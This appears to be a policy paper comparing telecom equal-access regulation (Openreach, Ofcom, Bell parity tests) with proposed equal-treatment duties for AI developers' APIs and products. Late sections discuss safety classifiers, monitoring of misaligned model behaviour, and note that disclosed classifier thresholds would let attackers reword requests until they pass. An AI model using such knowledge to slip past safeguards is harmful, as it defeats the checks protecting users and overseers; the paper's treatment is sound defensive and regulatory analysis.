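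Ofcom also sets minimum standards for installation and repair. It can use these to detect poor service but not unequal service, because Openreach could meet a standard overall while serving BT's customers first. One standard limited the share of very slow orders for Ethernet lines, which are dedicated business connections. This limit is useful because a supplier can improve its average while leaving a few difficult orders for months. In the year to March 2017, no more than 3 percent of orders could take longer than 159 working days, and Ofcom found that 3.18 percent did. It imposed no fine because the miss was narrow and service had improved overall. Openreach missed three standards in 2022–23 and again paid no fine.

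Outsiders can misread even accurate figures. After the 2022–23 investigation, some companies complained that the results on Openreach's website did not match Ofcom's. Ofcom explained that the website figures included products and areas that the standards did not cover.

For 2026 to 2031, Openreach no longer has to meet Ofcom's standards for copper-based broadband separately in each of seven regions, because customers are moving to full fibre. Openreach still has to report results by region, so Ofcom should be able to spot a local decline even if it doesn't show in the national figure.

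### Compliance bodies inside BT

The 2005 undertakings created an Equality of Access Board within BT to monitor whether the company kept its promises. Three of its five members were independent of BT. Under the 2017 commitments, a BT Compliance Committee took over this kind of work. BT (2024) lists three members, all non-executive directors of BT Group. Such directors do not manage the company day to day, but they have duties to it, so the new committee was formally less independent than the old board. One member, Allison Kirkby, became BT's chief executive in February 2024. In April, BT moved the committee's monitoring work to its Audit and Risk Committee.

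Openreach's board has a compliance committee too, and each company has a permanent office that investigates possible breaches. Ofcom's *Openreach monitoring report* (2023) says there are usually fewer than ten a year. BT and Openreach classify a breach as trivial if it is a technical failure with little or no effect on competitors, and as serious if it may have affected them directly. In 2023–24, Openreach reported two trivial breaches, and BT reported two trivial breaches and one serious one.

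Internal reviews uncovered these problems:

| What went wrong | Who found it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| In 2022 BT planners installed five cables in exchanges instead of ordering Openreach's equivalent product | A BT compliance team, checking controls that BT had introduced after similar breaches in 2008 and 2017 | BT retrained staff and added a yearly check |
| Openreach sold some CCTV products on unequal terms through an old sales channel | Openreach, during a review of older products | Openreach offered an equivalent product for new sales and changed the old one's price |
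| Openreach's contracts fell short on some service guarantees | Openreach, during a review of its contracts | Openreach improved its processes and paid rebates |

A competitor would have been unlikely to notice five cables inside BT's exchanges. An internal team can find such breaches because it has access to the building, the orders and the people who placed them. BT's committee classified the cable breach as serious mainly because it kept happening, although it had minimal effect on competitors.

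BT's assurance office received no formal complaints in 2023–24 or in earlier years. That may mean that competitors had few problems, or that they preferred to complain to Ofcom. Internal bodies also rely on staff to recognise and report breaches, which is less likely to work if senior managers are responsible for the breach.

### Information barriers

BT is Openreach's customer, its parent company, and its supplier of services such as payroll. BT's directors need some financial information from Openreach that BT's retail managers must not see. Some minor breaches happened because the two companies shared email, post rooms and accounting software, and the companies fixed them by separating the software and retraining staff.

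In a more serious case, senior people at BT Enterprise, which sold services to businesses, received a paper containing Openreach's confidential information. BT's assurance office investigated and found no evidence that the retail side had used it. It would have been hard to establish much more, because an access log can record who opened a document but not whether they mentioned it to a colleague or had it in mind when they next set a price.

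BT has since started logging the confidential Openreach information that its executive committee and investment board discuss. Reviewers can use the log to compare what senior people knew, and when, with later decisions.

### Ofcom's monitoring unit and the adjudicator

Ofcom set up its Openreach Monitoring Unit to check compliance with the 2017 commitments. The unit belongs mainly to Ofcom's enforcement team, so it can easily refer problems for formal investigation. Its staff meet BT's and Openreach's compliance offices separately, which lets them compare the two accounts. They also sometimes attend the board committees. The unit collects evidence from competitors too, but Ofcom warns that it will not necessarily resolve an individual company's dispute.

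If BT or Openreach does not volunteer enough information, Ofcom can issue a formal request, which the company must by law answer. But the answers can be wrong or incomplete. Ofcom's *Confirmation decision under section 139A of the Communications Act 2003* (April 2017) found that BT had broken the rules in responding to three such requests about Ethernet services.

The Telecommunications Adjudicator, which is independent of Openreach, helps the company and its customers solve practical problems. In January 2026, the adjudicator reported that some customers were struggling to get the right response from a support desk after a changeover (Telecommunications Adjudicator, 2026). A problem like that would rarely justify a formal investigation, but it can still delay a competitor and make it lose orders. The adjudicator is less useful if Openreach benefits from a problem and does not want to solve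 it.

### The deemed-consent case

Ofcom's best-documented enforcement case against Openreach concerned late Ethernet lines. Openreach promised in its contract to deliver by the 30th working day, and it owed the customer a month's line rental for each day after that, up to 60 days. In certain circumstances, however, the contract's "deemed consent" provision allowed Openreach to treat the customer as having agreed to a later date.

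If a line costs £500 a month and arrives 20 days late, Openreach owes £10,000. If Openreach afterwards records a 20-day extension on the order, it owes nothing.

Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision under Section 96C of the Communications Act 2003* (2017) found that BT had frequently added such extensions retrospectively in 2013 and 2014, including on completed orders, to reduce the compensation it owed. It cited evidence that senior managers at Openreach had done this deliberately and that its executive team knew. BT had also failed to notify customers properly. Ofcom established this partly by examining a sample from 8,600 orders Openreach completed over three months in 2014. BT had also underpaid compensation by £719,000 on 161 orders after customers successfully appealed against extensions.

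An external auditor examined Openreach's use of deemed consent in July and August 2015. On 14 August Vodafone, which bought these lines, brought a dispute to Ofcom. Ofcom resolved it by considering whether the conduct Vodafone described would break BT's obligations, without checking individual orders. Because of what it learned, Ofcom opened its own investigation that November and did check individual orders. It reached its decision in March 2017, more than four years after the practice began. The Equality of Access Board had existed throughout that time, but it was a customer's dispute that led to the investigation.

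Ofcom fined BT £42 million, after taking 30 percent off a provisional £60 million because BT admitted liability and settled. BT also had to compensate the affected companies. ISPreview's *Ofcom Slaps BT with £42 Million Fine* (2017) reports that BT set aside £300 million for this, about seven times the fine. The duty to compensate them was therefore probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

Ofcom found that BT had broken its published contract and its duty to supply on fair and reasonable terms. It did not find discrimination, and comparing BT's treatment with its competitors' might have shown nothing wrong. If Openreach had treated late orders from BT's retail arm the same way, all its customers would have had equally bad service. But BT as a whole loses nothing when one division fails to compensate another, whereas a competitor loses money, which is probably why BT agreed to compensate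 only outside companies.

Extending a delivery date retrospectively can also distort performance figures. If a regulator counts the share of orders that arrive by the agreed date, moving the date makes a late order count as on time. To detect this, the regulator needs the original date and a record of each later change, including when it was made.

### How the Bell companies had to prove equal service

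The United States rewarded its local telephone companies for treating competitors equally. Section 271, which Congress added to the Communications Act in 1996, barred a Bell company from selling long-distance service to customers in its home region until it had opened its local network to competitors. The FCC decided each application after consulting the state regulator and the Department of Justice.

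In December 1999 Bell Atlantic became the first company to win Section 271 approval, for New York. The FCC's *Application by Bell Atlantic New York for Authorization Under Section 271* (1999) explains that the company had to serve competitors as well as it served its own retail customers. For services with no retail equivalent, it had to give an efficient competitor "a meaningful opportunity to compete".

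Before the application, the accounting firm KPMG posed as a new telephone company and placed orders with Bell Atlantic. Hewlett Packard built the software connection between them. The test revealed many faults, which Bell Atlantic fixed before KPMG tested again. This approach can find problems before they hurt real competitors, but a supplier may recognise the test orders and handle them with extra care.

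After approval, Bell Atlantic had to keep reporting its performance and credit competitors' bills if it fell short. New York's regulator recalculated the reported results from raw data, so Bell Atlantic could not simply choose a convenient way to add them up. AT&T, then one of its competitors, argued that this recalculation was incomplete.

Competitors also objected that the plan combined too many measures, so good results in one area could hide bad results in another. They said it would not deter Bell Atlantic from targeting a single company. The Department of Justice worried about waivers, which Bell Atlantic could request if something unusual had affected its results. The FCC thought the plan was good enough overall, but agreed that one ground for a waiver, "unusual" or "inappropriate" behaviour by competitors, was vague.

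### A parity test step by step

If competitors' customers wait slightly longer than a Bell company's own customers in one month, the cause may be chance. A parity test estimates how likely that is. Bell Atlantic used a version called the modified z-test, which a group of its competitors had proposed:

z = (m₁ − m₂) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here m₁ is the average wait for competitors' customers and m₂ the average wait for the Bell company's own customers. The number of orders is n₁ for competitors and n₂ for the Bell company. The standard deviation, s, measures how much waiting times for the Bell company's own customers vary around their average. Bell Atlantic's *Statistical Methodologies* (2000), from the files of Virginia's state regulator, gives the same formula.

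Suppose a Bell company installs 10,000 lines for its own customers in a month. They wait 5.0 days on average, with a standard deviation of 3.0 days. It also installs 100 lines for competitors' customers, who wait 5.6 days on average. The calculation is:

1. The difference between the averages is 5.6 − 5.0 = 0.6 days.
2. The square root of 1/100 + 1/10,000 is about 0.1005.
3. Multiplying that by 3.0 gives about 0.301 days, which is roughly how much the difference would vary by chance.
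4. Dividing 0.6 by 0.301 gives about 1.99.

New York reversed the sign where necessary, so that a negative score always meant worse service for competitors. The score here is therefore −1.99, which is below the usual threshold of −1.645, so this company fails the test. That threshold was used because a Bell company that treated both groups identically would score below it by chance only about 5 percent of the time.

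Failing the test did not prove discrimination, so the FCC would then consider whether the difference was large enough to matter and look at the rest of the evidence. That step is essential when there are many orders. If competitors also had 10,000 orders in the example, a difference of 0.07 days (less than two hours) would be enough to fail.

The ordinary version of the test uses the variation in competitors' waiting times as well as the Bell company's, so erratic service to competitors can help the Bell company pass. If the standard deviation of competitors' waiting times were 6.0 days and everything else in the example stayed the same, the ordinary test would give a score of only about −1.0, and the Bell company would pass. The modified test would still give −1.99.

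### Small samples, false alarms and gaming

A new competitor may have only a few dozen orders a month, which makes unequal treatment harder to detect. With 50 orders instead of 100, the same 0.6-day gap gives a score of −1.41, and the Bell company passes. The formula is also less reliable for small groups, because a few unusual orders can have a large effect.

Regulators therefore turned to permutation tests. The analyst pools all the waiting times, draws a random group the size of the competitors' group, and records its average wait. A computer repeats this, perhaps 500,000 times. If 5 percent or fewer of the random groups have an average wait at least as long as that of the competitors' customers, chance is an unlikely explanation for the longer wait.

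*Carrier to Carrier Statistical Metric Evaluation Procedures*, a later set of rules for the north-eastern states, uses this approach for samples of every size, although Vermont kept the modified test for large ones. Each side normally needs at least ten orders, but six are enough if the other side has at least 30. Below the minimum, the company reports the figures without a score. The FCC wanted data even for very small groups, because a single high-capacity line could be worth a lot of money.

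False alarms are unavoidable when a regulator checks many measures. If a company treats everyone equally and the regulator runs 100 tests at the 5 percent level, about five will wrongly indicate discrimination. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real discrimination. AT&T wanted a looser threshold that would produce false alarms about 15 percent of the time, arguing that this would balance the two kinds of error. The FCC said AT&T had not provided enough evidence for this.

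New York's plan made some use of repeated results. It recorded a minor failure at a looser threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 21 percent, but erased it if the next two months were normal, which reduced the effective rate to about 10 percent. This was sensible because bad luck is less likely than a real problem to last for months, but it also meant that a supplier could give poor service for a month and have the failure erased after two normal months.

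The statistician J. D. Opdyke made the most serious criticism in *A Single, Powerful, Nonparametric Statistic for Continuous-data Telecommunications Parity Testing* (2005). He argued that the modified test has almost no ability to detect service that is more variable but no slower on average. Suppose half of a competitor's customers wait one day and the other half wait nine, while the Bell company's own customers nearly all wait about five. The averages are the same, so the score is zero. But the competitor cannot promise anyone an installation date, and customers will probably blame it for that. The FCC had expected the test to give at least weak protection against this.

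Opdyke also warned that a company could manipulate the score. Under the formula, if the Bell company's own waiting times became more variable, with a standard deviation of 4.0 days and the same average, the score in the earlier example would rise from −1.99 to −1.49. That is above the threshold of −1.645, so the company would pass without serving competitors any faster. Opdyke proposed running several tests, some of averages and some of variability, and using the strongest evidence of a difference after correcting for the number of tests.

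Exceptions could also favor the Bell company. If more than 30 percent of a competitor's faults came from one broken cable, the Bell company could exclude those faults after showing that it had repaired everyone's faults on that cable equivalently. This is reasonable, because one accident should not count as dozens of separate failures. But usually only the Bell company had the records needed to argue for an exception.

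### Auditing the long-distance business

A Bell company with permission to sell long distance at first had to do so through a separate affiliate. Section 272 required the affiliate to have its own staff and accounts and to deal with the Bell company at arm's length. Every two years, the Bell company had to pay for a joint federal and state audit, in which an independent auditor checked compliance.

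An audit like this can reveal a service that the affiliate received but competitors could not buy, or a payment that does not match the published price. But a competitor may lose customers well before the next audit, and an auditor may find nothing wrong if the affiliate and its competitors all pay the same excessive price.

In 2007 the FCC let the Bell companies sell long distance without these separate affiliates, subject to more limited safeguards. Without a separate affiliate, investigators have no distinct set of transactions to audit and have to work out how a single company divides its costs internally.

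### Strategic decisions and product design

A parity test needs two comparable services. When the FCC approved Bell Atlantic's application in 1999, New York was still developing measures for lines that could carry DSL, an early form of broadband, so its enforcement plan had none. Measures will often be missing for new services, which may be where competitors most need equal treatment.

A supplier can favour itself through the design of a product, even when regulators measure equal treatment well. This concern arose when BT chose G.fast, and it helped persuade Ofcom to separate Openreach further. A parity test would have shown only whether all retailers got G.fast equally quickly.

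Since 2017, BT's compliance staff have tried to monitor strategy directly. They attend investment board meetings where BT discusses major Openreach projects, and they check how the two companies agree on budgets. A set of tests determines when Openreach must involve BT in a commercial decision, for example when the decision is very large or departs from the approved plan. BT found the tests unclear in some cases and revised its guidance. In 2023–24, Openreach approved 104 commercial papers and sent only two of them to BT for a decision.

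That is reasonable evidence that BT was not interfering in most of Openreach's decisions. But Openreach's managers know that BT owns the company and sets its overall budget, so they may avoid proposing things BT would dislike, and an observer at a meeting would not see this. Ofcom has therefore also asked competitors whether Openreach takes their priorities into account and responds to their investment proposals. Their answers can draw attention to options that Openreach's managers did not propose, though competitors have an interest in complaining.

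In early 2023, Philip Jansen, then BT's chief executive, reportedly said that Openreach's fibre expansion would "end in tears" for competing networks. Ofcom wrote to him that the remark had caused significant concern. It was a rare public hint of how BT's leadership saw those networks, and it emerged through press reports rather than performance figures or an audit.

The broadband discount that Ofcom blocked in 2026 would have passed a parity test too, because Openreach offered it to all retailers on the same terms. But the discount threatened competing networks, which weren't buying the discounted service.

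## Could a developer's own products run on the same terms as outside customers?

BT had to build new systems before it and its competitors could order lines in the same way. AI developers are better placed, because some of their products already use the interface the developers sell. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) explains that Claude Code sets a default effort level (roughly, how long the model reasons) and sends it to the Messages API, which Anthropic also sells to outside customers.

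The simplest AI version of equivalence of inputs would turn this practice into a rule. A developer's own products would have to call the public API, and their requests would go through the same safety classifiers as customers' requests. The products could not use any model, feature or queue priority that customers could not buy. If a classifier blocked too much harmless work, both the developer and its customers would lose sales. Claude Code's use of the API does not show that Anthropic meets this standard, since priority and limits could still differ.

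Equal inputs also don't produce equally good applications. Anthropic says three changes in March and April 2026 made Claude Code worse for some users but didn't affect the API. The company lowered the default effort, introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short, which contributed to a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. A rival that called the API directly, without Anthropic's agent software, would have avoided all three. Some developers had suspected Anthropic of diverting computing power to newer models, which Besanson treated as a hypothesis to test. Anthropic's account, if accurate, points to mistakes in its own product instead. An equal-treatment duty should cover what the developer supplies and leave each firm free to build a better or worse application with it.

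### What would have to be the same

A full duty would cover at least ten items:

| Item | What the same terms would mean | Technically feasible? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Own products run only on versions customers can buy | Yes | No private version for the developer's best product |
| Release date | Own products and the API get a model on the same day | Yes | Own products wait until API safeguards are ready |
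| Safety classifiers | The same classifiers, with the same settings, screen both | Yes | Extra computing, and more false alarms in some products |
| Refusal settings | A vetted user has the same permissions in any tool | Yes, if tools can confirm who the user is | Identity checks and account linking |
| Rate limits | Equal limits for equal payment | Partly, because subscriptions and API access are priced differently | Less generous subscriptions |
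| Latency (response time) | The same queue and priority at the same price | Mostly | The developer can't protect its own users at busy times |
| Context length (how much text the model can handle at once) | The same maximum | Yes | More memory and computing |
| Tool features | Own products use only published features | Yes, after testing | Documentation, support and slower launches |
| Data retention | The same storage period and the same limits on who can look | Partly, because the developer holds both sides' data | Separate storage and access controls |
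| Advance notice | Product teams and customers hear about new models together | Partly | Leaks, and less joint design |

Most of these are business choices, and engineering is rarely the obstacle. The harder problems come from early access, shared computers, and the developer's knowledge of its competitors' traffic.

### Release dates and early access

OpenAI has sometimes released models in its own products before offering them through its API. ITPro reported that GPT-5.2-Codex went to paying ChatGPT users first, while OpenAI said it was working towards safe API access in the following weeks. OpenAI released GPT‑5.5 in ChatGPT and Codex on 23 April and in the API the next day, explaining in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) that "API deployments require different safeguards". In September, GPT-6 Astra was due to reach paying ChatGPT customers and API developers on the same timetable, after a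 small vetted group, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The gap shrank over these launches, but three announcements are weak evidence of a lasting policy.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible because it controls the instructions and tools around the model in its own product, whereas an API customer can connect the model to almost anything. Under a strict same-terms rule, OpenAI would have to keep a model out of Codex until the API safeguards were finished. Codex users would have waited one more day in April, but they could wait weeks for another model.

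A fixed maximum head start would be a reasonable compromise if it were short. As Lawrence noted in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years, while telephone networks get a major upgrade once or twice a decade. Models now change much faster than they did in those five years. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol about nine weeks after GPT-5.5, so a three-week head start would have covered a third of GPT-5.5's time as the newest model. Rapid replacement is also a reason to attach the duty to the interface and the release process rather than to each model, because a regulator that negotiated separate terms for each model might finish after the developer had replaced it.

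The head start can also begin before launch. Anthropic began tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before release, because each model behaves a little differently. Outside toolmakers need the same preparation and sometimes get it. OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners, and its announcement quotes Cursor's chief executive on how the model performed. Cursor, which competes with Codex, evidently had early access too, but OpenAI chose who took part, and there is no public record of whether Cursor started as early as the Codex team.

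A developer could equalise early access by offering competing toolmakers a test version when its own product team starts adapting to the model, under the same confidentiality rules. It could not safely share every early version, because an unfinished model may lack working safeguards and each additional tester makes a leak more likely. Researchers would therefore need a period of private testing, which would end when the developer began preparing a commercial product.

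Joint development goes further than tuning because a developer can train a model on the kinds of tools and tasks its own agent uses. Even with early access, a competitor would then be adapting to a model shaped around another product. It would help to publish the tool formats used in training and let customers submit test tasks through the same channel as the product team. BT had to use such a channel for requests to its network division. But someone would still have to choose which requests to train for, and sharing a channel would not make that choice neutral.

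### Safeguards and customer data

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card lists several layers of protection against cyber misuse: safety training, a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual users, and trust-based access. Safety training is part of the model, so it applies to everyone who uses the same version. A developer can also run the same monitor on requests from its own products and from customers.

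OpenAI has done something close to this for a different risk, misaligned behaviour such as unauthorised actions by the model. With GPT-6 Astra, it added monitoring for such behaviour to all external work in which the model uses tools. The system "parallels our internal setup" and requires significant computing power. The internal and external systems could still have different thresholds, but the example shows that a large developer can monitor on this scale.

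Enforcement against individuals is harder to equalise. OpenAI can identify an account in ChatGPT, but it may not know who is using a customer's application. In its developer documentation, OpenAI therefore asks customers to attach a separate identifier to each user's requests. If a user's suspicious security activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend only that user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may temporarily suspend the whole organisation, so a few hackers could interrupt a coding tool with 50,000 users. Sending identifiers largely fixes this, but it also lets OpenAI count a competing customer's users and see how active each one is.

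Refusal settings raise a similar problem. OpenAI offered verified security workers a less restricted GPT-5.5 "starting with Codex", which gave them a reason to choose OpenAI's tool. Equal treatment would let them use the same permissions in a competing tool. Anthropic's linked accounts already allow this for some vetted users, so the main work is connecting the verification systems and checking that each tool handles the permissions securely.

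If everyone had the same retention period, the developer would still hold its competitors' traffic. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, customers can sometimes ask it to retain none of their data, but it then applies extra blocks to individual requests. These customers may therefore have more requests refused.

Who may look at the data, and for what purpose, matters more. The model law by Ramzanali and Rajan would forbid a developer to use non-public business information from a customer's application to compete with that customer. Such a ban should still allow the developer to use data to run the service well. OpenAI had Codex study weeks of production traffic and write better methods for dividing work between computing cores, which increased text generation speed by more than 20 percent. Customers can benefit from that, but they would have good reason to object if the Codex product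 team studied which Cursor features people used most.

### Features, speed and scarce capacity

Outside customers sometimes get better terms than a developer's own products. GPT-5.5 had a context window of 400,000 tokens in Codex and one million in the API. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives API customers a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a choice of five effort levels. A rule that required identical limits could push a developer to cut the API's window to match its product's, which would help nobody. The duty should instead be to give customers terms at least as good as the product's.

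New tool features are a more likely source of advantage. Telephone history offers some support for requiring a developer's own products to use published interfaces. After American regulators weakened Bell's ban on connecting other companies' equipment, a standard phone jack let those companies build for its network. Lawrence reports that the number of equipment firms nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and links the change to new products such as answering machines. Under such a rule, an AI developer would have to document each feature and keep it stable enough for others to build on. That could slow experiments, so the requirement might apply only once the developer offers a feature to paying users.

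Speed depends partly on what users pay. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* would let developers sell different levels of service, provided they did not discriminate between customers who bought the same level. GPT-5.5 launched with a fast mode in Codex that was 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the cost. API customers could also pay 2.5 times the standard rate for priority processing, but the announcement doesn't specify how much faster it was. Only measurements could establish whether Codex users and API customers got the same service for the same premium.

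Part of any remaining gap may come from server location and caching. A developer can place its application's servers beside the model's, which saves time on each request. Prompt caching saves more time by storing the processed form of repeated text for reuse. Anthropic removes a prompt from the cache after a period of inactivity. A popular product can use its standard instructions often enough to keep them cached, while a small competitor's may expire between customers, even under the same rule. The developer could offer nearby servers and longer storage to anyone at a published price, but a small application's prompts would still be harder to keep cached than a large one's.

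When computing power runs short, some requests have to wait. Suppose a developer can handle 1,000 requests a second, while its own product and its outside customers each want 600. Sharing the shortage equally would give each side 500, a cut of one sixth. If the developer served its own product in full, outside customers would get only 400, a cut of one third. Ramzanali and Rajan would forbid developers from favoring their own products this way. They also cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation that found a large cloud company had put a partner ahead of a startup when supplying leading chips.

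Proportional sharing is technically simple, but the developer could manipulate it. By selling a cheap subscription with generous limits, it could increase demand for its own product and so that product's share of scarce capacity. Basing shares on usage before the shortage would reduce this problem but penalise a fast-growing young competitor. Letting everyone bid for priority wouldn't work, because the developer would be paying itself. Reserved capacity, offered in advance on equal terms, is probably the best of these options, though a startup may struggle to predict how much it needs.

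### Separating the model division from the product division

A developer could go further and run its models and its applications as separate divisions, as BT did with its network. The product division would buy access on published terms, and managers in the model division would earn no bonus from the product division's sales. This would help most with allocating scarce capacity and protecting competitors' data. The model division would have more reason to treat the company's coding agent as one large customer among several, and its staff would have to keep other customers' information from the product division.

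The main objection is that strict barriers between product and model teams could hinder safety work. Product staff often see new kinds of misuse early, and model developers need to hear about them quickly. One of the bugs behind Claude Code's problems came from the interaction between the product, the API and the model's extended reasoning, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Such barriers could have slowed that investigation.

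Those barriers don't have to apply to safety staff. A developer could put safety staff in the model division or in their own unit, with access to traffic from both its products and its customers. They could then warn a product team about an attack method without revealing what a competitor was building. BT's rules made comparable exceptions for security staff. Separating the divisions this way might even strengthen safety, because the people setting safeguards would not report to managers with product sales targets. Putting safety staff under the product division, or requiring permission for each exchange of information, would probably weaken their work.

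Splitting the company's ownership would be a much bigger step. Besanson considers it a last resort because it "destroys economies of scope", meaning the savings from running both businesses together. But the paper's baseline calculation values those savings at zero, so it gives no estimate of what a split would cost. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator lists a "Glass-Steagall for AI" among reforms for Congress to consider if AI investment crashes. The name refers to the 1933 American law that separated commercial from investment banking.

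People also feared that the break-up of Bell would harm research. According to Lawrence, the rate and variety of telecommunications patents rose afterwards, and Bell Laboratories did not produce fewer high-quality ones. This is encouraging but not decisive, because a telephone network carries what its users say, whereas an AI model generates the content itself, so its developer has more to supervise. For now, a shared interface and strict limits on the use of competitors' data would probably bring most of the benefit at a much lower cost. The case for reorganising would be stronger if audits kept finding gaps despite these measures.

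### Neutral Inference

Besanson and Celani proposed a way to test for such gaps in February 2026. They call it Neutral Inference, inference being the running of a trained model to answer requests. It would apply only when customers would find a service costly to replace, the supplier competes with them, and the supplier can worsen their service without changing its price. Such a developer would have three duties:

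- **Equal service quality.** Its own products could not get materially better service than similar customers, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk.
- **Open records of routing.** If the developer's assistant chose between several tools, the developer would record which tools were eligible, which one the assistant chose, and whether a commercial relationship affected the choice.
- **Fair access terms.** Similar buyers would get non-discriminatory terms and a quick way to settle disputes.

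The second duty would matter if, for example, a user asked a chatbot to check some code and the chatbot could call either the developer's own scanner or a rival's. The record would show which scanner the chatbot chose without disclosing the model's reasoning.

To compare service quality, an auditor would repeatedly measure response times, errors and denied requests for the developer's own products and for outside customers. Averages can hide occasional long waits, so the auditor would use the 95th and 99th percentile response times, within which 95 and 99 percent of requests finish. After controlling for region, load and service tier, the auditor would flag any gap of more than roughly 15 percent in those times, or in denials, that lasted over a rolling seven-day window. The developer could respond with documented, objective reasons for the gap.

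Suppose the 95th-percentile response time is 2.0 seconds for a developer's own product and 2.4 seconds for outside customers. The gap is (2.4 − 2.0) / 2.0, or 20 percent, so the audit flags it. Now suppose the auditor finds that the customers' servers are farther away and that distance adds 0.2 seconds to every request. The adjusted time for customers is 2.2 seconds, so the gap falls to 10 percent and the audit does not flag it.

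How an auditor adjusts for legitimate advantages is therefore as important as the threshold. Besanson and Celani accept that nearby servers and shared caches can give a product such an advantage. But a developer decides who may put servers nearby, and an auditor who subtracted the whole effect of distance would miss any unfairness in that decision.

A single percentage also works poorly for denials. If a developer denies 1.0 percent of its own product's requests and 1.2 percent of customers' requests, the relative gap is 20 percent, but the difference is only two requests per thousand. The auditor would need a minimum difference and a statistical test like the ones telephone regulators used. Weekly figures can also hide a brief failure. An hour is 0.6 percent of a week, so a severe hour-long slowdown during a competitor's product launch might barely change them.

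Neutral Inference is a proposal with no field results. Besanson found no systematic public measurements of these gaps as of April 2026, and later described a tolerance of 10 to 15 percent as a suggestion, not a result of the economic model. A developer could keep service to outside customers 14 percent slower indefinitely without triggering the audit, so smaller gaps that persist deserve some scrutiny too.

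### Testing safeguards as well as speed

In Besanson's fuller design, testers send identical requests through the developer's consumer product and its API at the same time of day for months. The comparison will be noisy because the product may add its own instructions, search results or tools. The auditor has to decide which of these to equalise and which, such as privileged access to a tool, to count as possible favouritism.

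*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) audited seven commercial relays, which pass customers' requests on to a model. Each test paired a request at the paid effort level with a control request, such as one at low effort, and compared their scores. One certification took seven pairs and cost $0.58. Twenty audits failed, including nine in which the relay seemed to have downgraded the service. In three audits, the paid request took longer than it did on an honest channel, so a long wait didn't guarantee sufficient reasoning. These tests were cheap and needed no inside access, but they compared what relays sold with what they delivered. Comparing a developer's own product with its API is harder when the product doesn't let testers choose the model or the effort level.

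Matched requests could test safeguards too. Suppose an auditor sends the same 500 harmless security requests through a developer's coding agent and a competing tool. Both block 35 of them, the developer's agent alone blocks another 5, and the competing tool alone blocks another 30. In total, the developer's agent blocks 40 requests (8 percent) and the competing tool blocks 65 (13 percent). The most informative requests are the 35 that only one product blocked. If each was equally likely to be blocked by either product, a split as uneven as 30 to 5 would happen by chance about once in 45,000 tests.

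That result would show that the two products were treated differently, but not why. The competing tool might add wording that sets off a classifier, or one test account might have a suspicious history. The auditor should repeat the test through the bare API, using new accounts with the same verification status. Requests that look harmful could get those accounts suspended, so the developer would have to authorise the test without telling the staff who run the classifiers which accounts are the auditor's. An output-only scanner needs a different test, because its users can't write prompts. The auditor could give it and a competing scanner the same code and compare the results.

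Finding out why a developer's own product and an outside customer get different results usually requires access to the developer's records. For each request, the developer could log the classifier's version, threshold and decision, and any weaker model that answered instead. An auditor could then check whether the developer's product had a private exemption or a looser threshold. The log should also record later changes to these settings, since a developer could equalise them just before an audit.

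The auditor also needs to know that both requests reached the same model. Attestation can help. The server's hardware signs a statement containing a digital fingerprint of the model file and software the server has loaded, and the auditor can compare fingerprints without seeing the model itself. But each statement covers only the server that signed it, so the auditor must also confirm that the requests went there and that no separate filter changed the answers.

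| Check | Access needed | Safe to publish | Better kept confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, denials and context length | Ordinary accounts, plus internal records to explain gaps | Most results | Individual customers' traffic |
| Matched safety requests | Test accounts authorised by the developer | Block rates for broad topics | The exact test requests |
| Classifier settings | Internal logs | Whether settings match and when they changed | Thresholds, scores and detailed instructions |
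| Model version | Signed statements and request records | Version names and fingerprints | Model files and server details |

Publishing everything would make the safeguards easier to defeat. An attacker who knew a classifier's threshold and could see its scores could reword a request until it passed. Publishing the exact test requests would also let a developer tune its system to treat those particular requests the same whether they came from its own products or outside customers. Publishing broad block rates is less risky, though breaking them down into very detailed categories could reveal which kinds of attack get through most often.

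Competitors would still need enough information to challenge a mistake. The developer could tell a customer which broad rule had blocked its request, and let an independent auditor see the score and threshold and check them against the settings for the developer's own product.

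## When does a difference in trust justify different treatment?

An audit might show that a developer's own scanner runs on a stronger model than any competing scanner can get. The developer could reply that it trusts its own product more, but it would need good reasons for that trust. If its product is safer because of a measure that a competitor could also take, the developer should let the competitor qualify for the same model by taking it. If the competitor can't match that measure, the developer has grounds for giving its own product different access, at least while that remains true.

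### What makes one use of a model safer

Most of the things that lower the risk have little to do with who owns the application:

| What lowers the risk | Does it come with ownership? | How an outsider could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Known identity | No, because the developer's products have outside users too | Verify its staff and its customers |
| Narrow interface | No, it depends on the tool's design | Offer a fixed task with a fixed kind of result |
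| Monitoring | Partly, because the developer already has the requests and the account records | Keep logs and let the developer's monitors run on them |
| Secure premises | Partly, because the developer controls its own offices and devices | Meet a security standard or work in an approved cloud |
| Legal accountability | No | Sign a contract with penalties and name a responsible officer |
| Record of compliance | No, a new product has none, whoever owns it | Start with limited access and build one up |
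| Quick withdrawal | Partly, because no outside contract stands in the way | Agree to immediate suspension |

Ownership matters least for knowing who uses a product. Anthropic owns Claude Security, but its users work for other companies, as do the users of a competing scanner. Ownership can even weaken accountability. A developer can sue an outside customer that breaks its contract, and can cut it off without losing much revenue if the customer is small. It can discipline its own product team, but it won't sue itself, and it loses sales if it suspends its own product.

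Physical premises matter less than they might seem to, because the model stays on the host's machines whoever built the application. The main things to protect are staff devices, login details and stored results. The host also doesn't have to be the developer. Anthropic notes that Amazon's GovCloud, where verified American government teams can now use Mythos 5.2, is operated by US citizens and built for work under ITAR, the American export rules for military technology.

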